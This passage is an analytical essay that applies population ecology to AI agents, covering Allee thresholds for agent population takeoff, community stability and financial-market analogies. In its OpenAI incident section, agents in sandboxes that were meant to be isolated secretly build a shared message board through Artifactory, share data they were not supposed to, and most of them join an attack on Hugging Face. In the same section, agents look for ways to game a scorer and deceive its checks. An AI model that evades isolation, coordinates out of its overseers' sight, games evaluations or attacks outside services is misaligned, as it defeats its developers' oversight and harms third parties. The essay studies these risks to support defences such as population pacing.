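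In Papale's simulation, a trace of A leads to more A. This is harder to find among AI agents, because a note in plain English helps any agent that can read it, including rival kinds, and so gives the writer's kind no advantage. Papale and colleagues mention a similar objection by the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argued that selection can't favor the way animals that feed on leaf litter collectively improve their surroundings, because the benefit to each animal is too remote. Notes favor the writer's kind only if other kinds can't use them, for example because the notes are in a private store or refer to tools that only one product has.

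The model fits better if A and B represent techniques or conventions instead of agents. A technique doesn't reproduce by itself, but each written example can lead another agent to use it and leave a new example. Each type then promotes its own spread, as in the simulation, and its numbers can grow even if each agent lasts only a few hours.

### The message board at OpenAI

The best evidence comes from the unapproved message board that OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents used in July 2026. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer, but all could reach Artifactory, a shared service for installing software.

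According to OpenAI's technical report, the first notes date from May, when an agent in a training run lacked a file it needed and left a message in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Agents started finding such notes the next day, and the notes gradually became a message board. Many notes, like the snails' soil, affected others only as a byproduct. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents saving notes as an external memory for themselves, which other agents then came across and recognized as a way to communicate.

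The agents also damaged the environment they had built. On July 4 they used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. Two days later OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which happened to erase the board, and then restarted its cybersecurity tests. By July 8 the agents had created a new board.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined this second board for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations. The board's founder, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible, sent a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953.

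Within ten hours, agents were using the board to pass work to one another. A new agent with the same task as the founder, but a much larger budget, asked for the founder's notes. The founder posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects. The new agent read that the founder had already inspected a certain piece of code, so it decided not to inspect it again. It went on to coordinate hundreds of agents. Other agents left scripts that would post information about the scoring process to the board after the agents had submitted their work and shut down.

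As messages accumulated, they also changed which conventions were useful. By July 10 the top level of the board had so many entries that one agent had trouble using it and created a personal mailbox where others could leave replies. Another agent had created one about five hours earlier, but nobody ever posted in it. The later mailbox caught on slowly. About eight hours after it was created, another mailbox appeared, and within minutes an agent that looked at that one made its own, which eventually held 124 entries. This was imitation, as in Vaid's experiments, but the example would have remained available even if its maker had stopped running.

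On July 13, after one agent had posted under another's name by mistake, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent them. At least 19 published signing keys that day. Many of the board's agents, including its main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because an outside process had ended them. Yet a later wave of agents found the board and adopted the signatures. Wijk and colleagues did not study this wave because it fell outside the dates they had agreed on with OpenAI, but it is the closest counterpart in the incident to Papale's extinctions.

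Discoveries accumulated in the same way. One agent posted a finding about the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Another agent reproduced it, and hundreds dropped other projects to build on it. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period joined the resulting attack.

### What the board preserved and what it changed

A shared record can also preserve mistakes. The agents had found a way to work out the answers to their tasks without solving them. OpenAI's scorer checked only the answers, so they could have submitted the ones they had, but they had read a public paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also check their method. The founder passed this belief on with its other notes, and hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive a check that did not exist.

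Agents did correct other errors on the board. When their virtual computers restarted unexpectedly, some agents first attributed it to a lack of memory, but this theory lost support after others reported restarts that didn't fit. Agents could observe a restart and keep posting, but they stopped running as soon as they submitted an answer, so they never learned how the scorer had treated it. Shared notes are probably least reliable on questions like scoring, where agents stop running before they can learn the outcome and report it.

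By Laland's test, the board was a significant change to the environment, and it clearly altered what later agents did. It is less certain whether it altered which agents did well. Wijk and colleagues judge that agents reached milestones together that even very long-lived agents could not have reached alone, but they base this on the transcripts, since nobody ran the same agents without a board for comparison. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the incident, to read the enormous record. They warn that it made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

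According to OpenAI, the board did not improve the agents' scores. It also did not cause more agents to run, because OpenAI decided how many to start. But it attracted agents that were already running, and Crawley and Tanaka count such agents as additions to a population. By that definition, the size of the board's population depended on what earlier agents had left there, as in the model with notes.

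There is some evidence of slower feedback through training. The model behind most of the activity was in training while the first board existed. OpenAI later found that agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate during training and that training had reinforced this behavior. In one training run, the rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to, became much more common. OpenAI thinks this likely made it easier for the agents to come up with the July board.

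If that is right, erasing the first board removed the notes, but the habit of making them remained in the model's weights. Agents started two separate boards within hours of each other on July 8, and the founder of the larger one did not know about the other, which fits this explanation. But OpenAI also believes the behavior first arose because it had trained its models to work together through an official tool. That training alone might have produced the July board, even if the first one had never existed. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without access to any shared storage and see whether it still builds boards.

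### Code that later agents inherit

AI-written code is a much larger shared environment, but the evidence about its effects is weaker. Simone Daniotti and colleagues estimated that by the end of 2024, AI was writing roughly 30% of new Python functions by US contributors on GitHub. Agents working on GitHub projects now read code that earlier models wrote, use its tools and often follow its style.

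*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) extends the idea of niche construction, by analogy, to coding agents that reshape the codebases they work in. It does not measure whether the changes favor some agents over others, so this case meets only the condition that agents change their environment.

An experiment could test whether agents write code that favors their own kind. Researchers could have two kinds of agent each build the same program from scratch, then give new agents of both kinds the same repairs to make in both versions. If each kind did better in the code its own kind had written, companies would have a reason to stay with the agent they started with, even after a better one appeared. They would have no such reason if the same kind did better in both versions. Agents might also write code that is hard for all later agents to work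 with, which would lower K for every kind.

### Text that later models learn from

Language models learn mostly from text, and they write a growing share of the text on the web. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a niche-construction problem. A model that represents its training text faithfully may represent a world that earlier models partly made up. The paper does not model this feedback, but others have studied parts of it.

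In a 2024 *Nature* article, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues describe training a small language model on text from Wikipedia, then training each new version on text generated by the previous one. The output got worse with each generation. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Rare content disappears early in this process because each model underrepresents it, leaving even less of it in the next model's training data. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each round, the decline was much smaller.

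These experiments are good evidence that the feedback is possible, but they replaced most or all of the old text in every generation. The web keeps most of its old pages. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the data with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, the error from noisy data grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's data replace the last, so after ten rounds it is ten times what it was after one. If all the earlier data remain, the multiple after n rounds is

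1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which is about 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65. Experiments with language models gave a similar result. In the terms of the model with notes, old human text that doesn't decay protects later generations from the mistakes of earlier ones.

Machine-written text can affect how later models behave even when average quality holds steady. In 2025 Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes repeated details from a fictional scenario that the company's researchers had used to study deception in an older Claude model. The researchers had published the older model's transcripts, and some of them ended up in the new model's training data. The company noticed because the details were distinctive. A habit picked up from millions of ordinary web pages would be much harder to trace.

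This case shows that one model's output can change another model's behavior, but it doesn't show whether the change made the later model more or less successful. Nobody has measured that effect for the web as a whole. A developer can remove the machine-written text it recognizes in its own training data, but the pages stay online for other developers to collect. OpenAI erased its agents' first board by replacing a single service, but no company controls every copy of a text that has spread across the web.

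## Population size as a threshold for growth

Shared notes and tools let agents benefit from one another's work, so an agent may do better in a large population than in a small one. A rise in per-capita growth with population size is called an **Allee effect**. The logistic equation leaves this out, since its per-capita growth is highest when the population is small. Allee effects matter for safety because a kind of agent that dies out in tests with a few copies might multiply when there are thousands.

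### Allee's goldfish

The effect is named after the American zoologist Warder Clyde Allee, who published its best-known demonstration with E. S. Bowen in 1932. As Allee recounts in *The Social Life of Animals* (1938), they put ten goldfish together in a liter of water containing poisonous colloidal silver, and ten more in separate liters of the same mixture. They repeated this seven times. The grouped fish survived for 507 minutes on average and the isolated fish for 182. Slime from the fish turned much of the silver into a less toxic form, and each grouped fish had only a tenth as much silver to deal with.

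All the fish died, so the experiment measured how long they survived, not population growth. Biologists call an improvement in one part of fitness, such as survival, a component Allee effect. They call the effect demographic if the population's overall growth rate rises. *Demographic and Component Allee Effects in Southern Lake Superior Gray Wolves* warns that a component effect need not produce a demographic one, because something else may offset it. For instance, grouped fish might survive a poison longer but run out of food sooner.

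A demographic Allee effect can be weak or strong. One standard equation, used in *The Spatial Spread and the Persistence of Gene Drives*, gives growth per individual as

r(1 − n)(n − a)

where n is the population as a fraction of its carrying capacity. With a = −0.2, the population grows at any size below capacity, but slowly while it is small, which is a weak effect. With a = 0.2, it shrinks if it is below 20% of capacity and grows if it is above, which is a strong effect. Only a strong effect has a threshold.

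Evidence for such thresholds in nature is limited. *The evidence for Allee effects*, a 2009 review, found conclusive evidence of Allee effects in 59 animal species but no evidence of a critical density for most populations. More than half of the studies it covered failed to separate component effects from demographic ones. The same mistake is easy to make with AI agents, because a team outperforming a single agent is evidence only of a component effect.

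### Growth without collaboration

Crawley and Tanaka published their model in October 2026. It begins with agents that work independently. In each round, every agent makes one attempt to add agents to the population. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ the average number of agents that a success adds, μ the fraction of existing agents lost per round, and τ the length of a round. Then

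τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ).

The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if it is smaller. Suppose that 10% of agents are lost per round (μ = 0.1) and that two successes add one new agent on average (κ = 0.5). The population then grows only if agents succeed more than 20% of the time. If they succeed 15% of the time, it shrinks by 2.5% per round, whatever its size.

### How collaboration creates a threshold

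In the second version of the model, all N agents make one joint attempt per round, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κ agents for each existing one, so that

τ dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ).

The population still needs a success rate above μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit, but the success rate now depends on the number of agents.

To find out how, they treat an attempt as a search through branching sequences of steps. They assume that each extra step of depth resolves a fixed fraction of the cases that would otherwise fail, so the chance of failure falls exponentially with depth. But each step also multiplies the number of possible paths by a factor B, so the work grows exponentially too. If useful work is proportional to N, then multiplying the agents by B lets them search one step deeper. These assumptions together make the chance of failure a power of N:

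p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate measured in a test with N_ref agents, and β is the collaboration gain. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to p_crit and solving for N gives the critical population:

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10%, but growth requires 20%. With a collaboration gain of 0.035, each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by 2.4%. The threshold is 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. The table uses the 10% loss rate and the κ of 0.5 from the earlier example.

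| Agents | Chance of success | Growth per agent, per round |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −5.0% |
| 100 | 15.6% | −2.2% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +1.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +4.1% |

The laboratory would see its 16 agents dwindle and might conclude that the model was safe at any scale. Crawley and Tanaka call growth above the threshold "takeoff", though with these numbers it starts slowly. A population of 600 would need about 94 rounds to double. That would be more alarming if a round lasted an hour than if it lasted a month, but the population model doesn't specify the length of a round.

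The threshold depends on agents sharing the gains as well as working together. Suppose agents search without communicating, each with a 0.1% chance of success per round, but any success benefits all of them, as in the joint model. The chance of at least one success per round is 1 − 0.999^N, which passes 20% at 224 agents. Keeping agents from discussing their work would therefore not remove the threshold if one agent's success still benefited the rest.

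### Small errors, large differences

Because β is in the exponent as 1/β, small changes in the measurements move the threshold a long way.

| Change to the example | Critical population |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Collaboration gain of 0.07 instead of 0.035 | 86 |
| Required success rate of 25% instead of 20% | about 2,900 |
| Tested success rate of 12% instead of 10% | 244 |

Defenders could cause the change in the third row by raising the loss rate from 10% to 12.5%. The last row is more worrying because an update that made the tested agents slightly more capable would switch a population of 300 from shrinking to growing, without any agents being added.

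### Gains, losses and scarcity

The most important of Crawley and Tanaka's stated assumptions may be that a success adds agents in proportion to N. If each success instead added 50 agents regardless of population size, the population in the example would level off at about 73. A population of 10,000 would gain about 14 agents per round and lose 1,000. A forecaster would therefore need to know whether the resources a success makes available grow with the number of agents sharing them.

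The model also assumes that each agent faces the same risk of loss however many there are, but large populations are probably easier to notice. If every additional 1,000 agents raised the loss rate by one percentage point, the population in the example would grow only when it had between roughly 870 and 2,000 agents, and it would settle at the upper figure. If the increase were two points, the population would not grow at any size.

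But each agent's risk of being shut down could also fall as numbers rise. Suppose a security team can shut down at most 50 agents per round, there are no other losses, and each agent working alone adds 0.1 agents per round on average. The team can eliminate any population below 500 but falls behind a larger one. This is a strong Allee effect without collaboration, so Crawley and Tanaka's result that independent agents have no critical population holds only while defenders can keep up with the population's growth.

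The logistic equation adds a limit from scarcity, which we can include by letting κ fall linearly as the population grows, reaching zero when there is nothing left to gain. If κ reaches zero at 100,000 agents, the threshold rises only from 463 to about 480, and growth stops at around 36,000. If κ reaches zero at 10,000, still more than 20 times the original threshold, the population shrinks at every size because the collaboration gain in this example is so small that scarcity cancels it.

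### The role of chance

The growth equation describes averages, but a joint attempt either succeeds or fails for everyone. With the numbers above, a success multiplies the population by 1.4 and a failure multiplies it by 0.9. At 463 agents, one attempt in five succeeds, so the average change is zero. Over many rounds, however, the population tends to shrink, because one success and four failures together multiply it by 1.4 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.92.

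*Pushed beyond the brink*, a mathematical study of Allee effects in changing environments, recommends using the geometric mean of fitness in such cases and shows that random variation can turn a weak Allee effect into a strong one. Using the geometric mean, the success rate in the example has to reach 23.8%, which takes about 1,890 agents instead of 463. The gap is smaller if the population changes less in each round.

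Chance also makes it unsafe to stay just below the threshold. One success would raise a population from 400 to 560, where the average growth rate is positive. A critical population is therefore better understood as a range over which the odds shift than as a line between safe and dangerous numbers.

### Does the work of many agents add up?

The formula for p(N) assumes that useful work is proportional to the number of agents. Crawley and Tanaka also consider three alternatives. If work grows as N^0.72, so that doubling the agents adds only about 65% more work, the threshold in their example rises from 463 to 1,714 agents. If a bottleneck makes work level off at around 1,500 agents, the threshold is about 550, but it exists only if the collaboration gain is above 0.0259. If extra agents interfere with one another and work declines beyond 1,500 agents, the population grows only between 761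 and 2,610 agents. They note that this last case applies only when congestion is unavoidable, because agents that could sit idle or split into separate groups would avoid the decline.

Experiments support each of these possibilities for some tasks. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance typically rises to a peak and then falls as agents are added, while token use grows with the square of the number of agents. On logic problems, one Llama model's accuracy dropped by about 27% between one agent and eight.

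Similar agents also duplicate one another's work. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how many independent agents a team is worth. If ρ is the correlation between two agents' answers, N agents are worth

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. On one set of hard multiple-choice questions, 30 agents that debated their answers produced no more variety than a single agent. If we put this effective number into Crawley and Tanaka's formula, a correlation of 0.001 raises the threshold in the example to about 840 agents. A correlation of 0.01 makes growth impossible, because the population is never worth more than 100 independent agents.

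Those teams consisted mostly of small models answering the same question, which is nearly the worst case for pooling work. Agents that divide a large project have more to gain from numbers. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), the largest such test that Crawley and Tanaka cite, gave agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol six hours to rebuild a complex program without seeing its source code. The agents chose their own subtasks, with no central manager. Across five programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with eight, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. For one of them, the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

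These results can also be used to check forecasts from small teams. Fitting the formula to one and eight agents gives a collaboration gain of about 0.008 and predicts a pass rate of 22.5% for 128 agents, well below the actual 28.8%. Fitting it to one and 128 agents gives a gain of about 0.026. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, the lower gain would put the threshold at 26 million agents and the higher one at about 1,560. A laboratory that stopped testing at eight agents could overestimate the threshold by a factor of more than 16,000.

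### How far the evidence is from the modeled task

Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that rebuilding a program is not the same as adding agents to a population. The closest public data they found are OpenAI's results on a computer-security benchmark and a web-search benchmark, each with one, four and 16 agents at five levels of reasoning effort. The fitted collaboration gains range from 0.025 to 0.069 on the security tasks and from 0.113 to 0.328 on the search tasks. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the security range alone gives thresholds from 88 to about 1,780. Each fit uses three data points, so Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a check that the model is not obviously wrong.

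More capable agents may gain less from collaboration. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues compared 260 configurations with equal computing budgets. They found a threshold of single-agent performance above which more agents were unlikely to help, and this threshold correctly predicted whether teams helped in 94% of further tests. The search results fit this pattern, with the gain falling from 0.328 at the lowest reasoning effort to 0.113 at the highest, but in the security results the gain was greatest at the highest effort.

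This complicates Crawley and Tanaka's warning that better agents lower the threshold. When the tested success rate in their example rises from 10% to 12%, the threshold drops to 244 only if the collaboration gain stays the same. If the gain fell from 0.035 to 0.028, the threshold would not drop at all.

Many of the reported benefits of teamwork may also come from extra computing power. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies that compared teams with single agents. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten one answer from a single agent, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts and combine the answers. This matters less for population growth than for choosing a product, because each new agent normally brings its own computing power, but it affects what a safety limit should measure. If computing power explains most of the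 gain, 100 agents with a lot of computing power each could be as dangerous as 1,000 with little, and a limit on the number of agents alone would not account for this.

### Ecological red teaming

Red teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. Developers already do this with groups of agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), for example, studies how interacting agents fail, and the company acknowledges much uncertainty about what happens at scale. Crawley and Tanaka object that such tests hold the number of agents fixed. They propose **ecological red teaming**, in which developers measure how the success rate changes with population size, p(N), how many agents a success could support, κ, and how quickly defenders remove agents, μ. Developers can then use the model to estimate the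 critical population from these three measurements.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found independent evidence that testing at only one population size can mislead. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, they had pairs of agents repeatedly choose between two words and rewarded them for matching. Larger populations settled on the same word more reliably, and above a certain size nearly every population that reached agreement chose the same one. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For one pair of words, individual Llama agents preferred one, but groups of six or more leaned toward the other. They simulated the large populations from the models' measured choice probabilities instead of running thousands of models. The results support testing at several sizes. However, the populations could not grow,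 so the results are not evidence for or against a takeoff threshold.

Ecologists can find a threshold directly by starting populations at different sizes and seeing which survive. *ASCENT*, a simulation of animals on the island of Príncipe, did this with starting populations of 50 to 1,000. Those that started below about 300 died out and the others recovered, although nobody had programmed that number into the simulation. Doing the same with misaligned agents would be reckless outside strict confinement. Developers can instead measure the success rate on harmless stand-in tasks at several fixed population sizes, then use a population model to calculate the threshold without letting a population grow. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the model and on how well the stand-in tasks represent the real ones.

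Such measurements also need many trials. Collaboration gains of 0.035 and 0.07 put the threshold at 463 and 86 agents, but the predicted success rates with 32 agents are close, at 12.2% and 14.3%. After 1,000 joint attempts, the standard error of a measured rate would still be about one percentage point. Testing larger groups separates the two predictions more clearly but costs more per attempt. Ecologists face a similar difficulty. Anderson, Gillingham and colleagues (2025) note in *Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?* that ecologists have quantified few Allee effects in nature, partly because it is hard to link a mechanism to a change in population.

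### Population pacing

**Population pacing** means increasing the number of deployed agents gradually, measuring how their collective abilities change, and staying below the estimated critical population. Crawley and Tanaka want developers to re-estimate that number for every new generation of models. They present pacing as a complement to slowing the growth of individual models' capabilities, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026.

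The limit should apply to the number of agents that can collaborate or share gains, which may differ from the number a company runs. Two isolated groups of 300 agents are each below the threshold of 463, but together they exceed it if they find a way to pool their work, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did in July. *The spread of non‐native species* describes the same effect among invading animals and plants, whose small outlying populations can die out in places where a larger one would thrive. Keeping groups apart may therefore allow a company to run more agents in total at the same risk.

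Developers could also try to raise the threshold. Anderson and colleagues simulated disrupting the behavior of stoats, an invasive predator, to make it harder for them to find mates, so that an Allee effect would help eradicate them. Developers could similarly restrict agents' communication and shared storage. If this halved the collaboration gain in the example, the threshold would rise from 463 to about 13,400. These restrictions would also make the agents less useful for work that benefits from collaboration, and they would do little to raise the threshold if agents could still share the gains of independent attempts.

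Pacing works only for agents whose numbers somebody controls, so it can't cover models that people have already downloaded. If a single agent's success rate exceeds the ratio of losses to gains, the population can grow from one agent, so only a limit of zero would prevent growth.

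## Whether a community of many kinds of agents stays stable

We can't tell from a safe limit for one population what will happen to the other kinds of agent that share its environment. Kinds compete, exploit one another and use what others leave behind, so a change in one can spread to many. Ecologists call a community **stable** if the numbers of every kind return to their earlier levels after a small disturbance. Suppose a bug shuts down 2% of a company's shopping assistants. If the community is stable, the numbers of assistants and of the agents that depend on them eventually return to their earlier levels, whereas in an unstable community they drift further from those levels.

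A community persists if no kind of agent dies out, but it can persist without being stable. Predator and prey numbers, for example, can cycle forever without settling. A stable community can be bad for people. If scam bots always make just enough money from victims to replace the bots they lose, their numbers hold steady and the scams continue.

### The community matrix

To test for stability, ecologists record how each kind affects its own growth and the growth of every other kind when all are close to their steady numbers. These effects form a grid called the **community matrix**. The entry in row i and column j is the effect of kind j on kind i, which is positive if j helps i and negative if j harms i. The diagonal entries are each kind's effect on itself. They are usually negative because crowding slows growth, and a more negative entry means stronger self-regulation.

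Two kinds are enough to show how the test works. Let x and y be how far each kind is above its steady number, and let both have a self-regulation of 1:

dx/dt = −x + ay

dy/dt = −y + bx

A disturbance then grows or shrinks at the two rates −1 ± √(ab), the eigenvalues of the matrix. If each kind helps the other a little, with a = b = 0.5, the rates are −0.5 and −1.5 and the disturbance fades. If a = b = 1.2, one rate is +0.2 and the disturbance grows. It also grows if each kind harms the other this strongly, with a = b = −1.2, because ab is still 1.44.

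If one kind gains at the other's expense, with a = 1.2 and b = −1.2, the square root is an imaginary number. The populations then swing around their steady numbers, but the community is still stable because the swings die away as fast as a disturbance would if the kinds did not interact.

### May's limit on complexity

Until the 1970s, most ecologists believed that communities with many species and many connections were more stable than simple ones. In 1972 the theoretical ecologist Robert May showed that the opposite holds for communities put together at random. Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, describe the proof. May gave every species the same self-regulation, d. Each species then had a probability C of affecting any other, and May drew the strength of each effect from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A large community of S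 species is almost certainly unstable if

σ√(SC) > d.

The square root arises because each species is affected by about SC others. Some of these effects are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel, and their combined size grows more slowly than their number. The community is stable only if self-regulation outweighs this combined effect.

With σ = 0.3, C = 0.1 and d = 1, the left side is 0.95 for a community of 100 kinds of agent, so the community is stable. At 200 kinds it is 1.34, and the community is unstable. The limit is about 111 kinds. A community of 200 would be stable if each kind interacted with 5% of the others instead of 10%. If a common protocol let every kind affect every other, C would rise to 1 and the limit would fall to about 11. These values are invented, so the example shows how the limit changes with C but does not estimate the limit for real agents.

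May's result also assumes that effects stay equally strong as connections multiply. But an agent that works with 100 others probably depends less on each of them than one that works with ten. If σ falls in proportion to 1/√(SC), new connections don't bring the community closer to the limit. Allesina and Tang acknowledge that generalist species typically interact more weakly with each partner than specialists do.

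### Which relationships steady a community

Real relationships aren't random, because a predator and its prey affect each other in opposite ways and two competitors harm each other. Allesina and Tang worked out how May's limit changes when every pair has a relationship of a particular type. If one side of each pair gains and the other loses, σ√(SC) can reach about 2.75d before the community becomes unstable. If half the pairs compete and half help each other, it can reach only 0.61d. If all pairs help each other, the condition for stability is

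σ(S − 1)C√(2/π) < d.

The table applies these conditions to the invented community, again with C = 0.1 and d = 1. For competition, it uses a formula from *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023). All the limits are approximate, especially the small ones.

| Relationship within each pair | Most kinds if σ = 0.3 | Most kinds if σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One gains, the other loses | 840 | 7,570 |
| Random | 111 | 1,000 |
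| Both lose | 43 | 400 |
| Half both lose, half both gain | 41 | 370 |
| Both gain | 42 | 126 |

Communities based on mutual benefit are harder to keep stable because the effects are all positive, so they add up instead of canceling. Cutting interaction strength to a third raises the other limits about ninefold but the limit for mutual benefit only threefold. This is awkward for companies, which want their coding, testing and documentation agents to make one another more useful, because a shortage of one would then reduce demand for the rest. The same feedback can also increase demand, so an unstable community of helpful agents may grow rapidly rather than collapse, at least until some resource runs short.

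Allesina and Tang also tested more realistic patterns of who interacts with whom. With C = 0.25, σ = 0.5 and d = 2, predator-prey communities with random links were usually stable up to 745 species. The limit fell to 295 in a standard food-web model, which arranges species by what they can eat. Communities based on mutual benefit were least stable when specialists shared their few partners with generalists, as agents would if they all relied on the same popular services. These comparisons assumed that interactions had the same average strength in every arrangement, which may not be true of real communities.

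A community can pass the limit without losing any members. Standish's *The Role of Innovation within Economics* describes what might follow as inventors keep adding products and techniques to an economy. Disturbances fade more and more slowly until they stop fading, and cycles or chaos begin. Further additions eventually cause bankruptcies, which remove enough companies or techniques for the rest to persist. Then the process starts again. If agent markets work like this, they will spend much of their time near the limit, with many small failures and a few large ones. However, Standish's evidence comes from a simulated ecosystem, and regulators or large companies may act before a market reaches that point.

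### Trading strategies that depend on one another

Financial markets are the best-studied case of many kinds of program affecting one another. In the 1990s J. Doyne Farmer proposed studying them as ecosystems, and his *Market force, ecology and evolution* describes a web of who profits from whom, much like a food web. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) develops the idea by simulating a market with one stock, one bond and three strategies. Value investors buy the stock when it costs less than they think it is worth. Trend followers buy when the price has been rising, and noise traders buy and sell mostly at random. A strategy's population is the money invested in it, which grows or shrinks with its returns.

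All three strategies earn about 2% a year when noise traders hold roughly 43% of the money, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%. Scholl and colleagues measured a community matrix near this equilibrium. The table converts it into the change in each strategy's yearly return, in percentage points, when the strategy that heads the column gains one percentage point of the market's wealth.

| Effect on | Noise traders | Value investors | Trend followers |
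|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Value investors | +0.27 | −0.11 | +0.22 |
| Trend followers | +0.11 | +0.15 | −0.19 |

Each strategy earns less as it grows, and trend followers' returns fall the most. Each earns more when either of the others grows, because the growing strategy moves prices in ways the others can exploit. Mutual benefit usually threatens stability, but the three strategies' shares of wealth must add up to 100%, so they can't all grow at once. With this constraint, the matrix implies a stable equilibrium, but one in which a small disturbance takes about 16 years to shrink by half.

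The relationship between two strategies can also change with the mix of strategies. When value investors held 55% of the money, growth in trend following reduced value investors' returns, while trend followers still gained from value investors. The relationship had changed from mutual benefit to predator and prey, although the rules of both strategies were the same. A community matrix measured at one mix can therefore be wrong for another, which is a serious limitation for agents whose numbers double within a month.

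The simulated market had a stable equilibrium, but luck affected returns so much that each strategy's share of the money kept drifting. After 200 simulated years, the shares were often more than 20% away from equilibrium. Scholl and colleagues calculate that confirming a strategy is 20% better than holding an index of US stocks, after allowing for risk, would take about 400 years of returns. Money therefore moves toward better strategies very slowly.

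Prices became most volatile when trend followers were rich and value investors had just lost money. The three strategies' shares of wealth accounted for 79% of the variation in volatility and 33% of the variation in how far prices were from true value. This is good evidence, but only within this model, that the mix of strategies can cause instability without outside news. Real markets have far more strategies, and Scholl and colleagues leave open whether new ones would make a market more or less stable.

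### Crashes that last less than a second

Programs can also disturb prices too quickly for people to respond. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) found 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in US stock prices from 2006 to 2011. In each one, the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds.

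The sizes of crashes shorter than about 0.65 seconds and spikes shorter than about 0.95 seconds followed a different statistical pattern from those of longer events. Johnson and colleagues noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to recognize a threat to the king, and concluded that only machines were trading at shorter timescales. They explained the events with a version of the minority game, arguing that very fast programs have to be simple, so many of them use the same few strategies. In their model, adding traders with random strategies reduces the size of a crash by a factor of up to 1.4, while adding traders that do the opposite of the most popular strategies reduces it by a factor of about 10.

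Later data favor a simpler explanation for most of these events: a modest order can cause a large price jump if traders have canceled most of the offers that would normally absorb it. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) reports 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021 among 100 heavily traded US stocks. A third of the 2021 events happened on one day in January, during a short squeeze, in which rising prices force traders who had bet against a stock to buy it. Most events occurred soon after the main trading session opened or closed. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened beforehand, and the largest price jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading.

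These findings don't require a crowd of fast machines, because people and slow programs can cancel offers too. Henrichs and colleagues do not exclude other causes, and they lacked the complete record of offers needed to trace each event. Many programs canceling at the same moment would also be a form of crowding. A gap in one stock's offers also doesn't explain crashes in many stocks at once. Turiel and Aste (2022), in *Heterogeneous Criticality in High Frequency Finance*, found that small joint crashes mostly involve rarely traded stocks, while large ones center on big, heavily traded stocks. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* reports that official investigators of a sudden swing in US government bond prices in October 2014 had data on individual participants and still found no clear single cause.

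All of this evidence concerns prices, and a stock can crash and recover without any trading program shutting down. The evidence shows that interacting programs can leave a market fragile, but not whether their populations are stable. Most of the programs were also much simpler than AI agents. The language-model traders that Ross and colleagues tested are more like AI agents, and their prices became far less accurate when they all read the same misleading comments.

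### Losing a widely used agent

May's criterion covers only small disturbances, but a company can withdraw an agent that thousands of others use. Ecologists call a species a keystone if removing it changes a community far more than they would expect from its abundance. In the 1960s Robert Paine kept removing starfish from a stretch of rocky shore in Washington State. Mussels, which the starfish had been eating, spread over the rocks, and the number of species Paine was tracking fell from 15 to 8.

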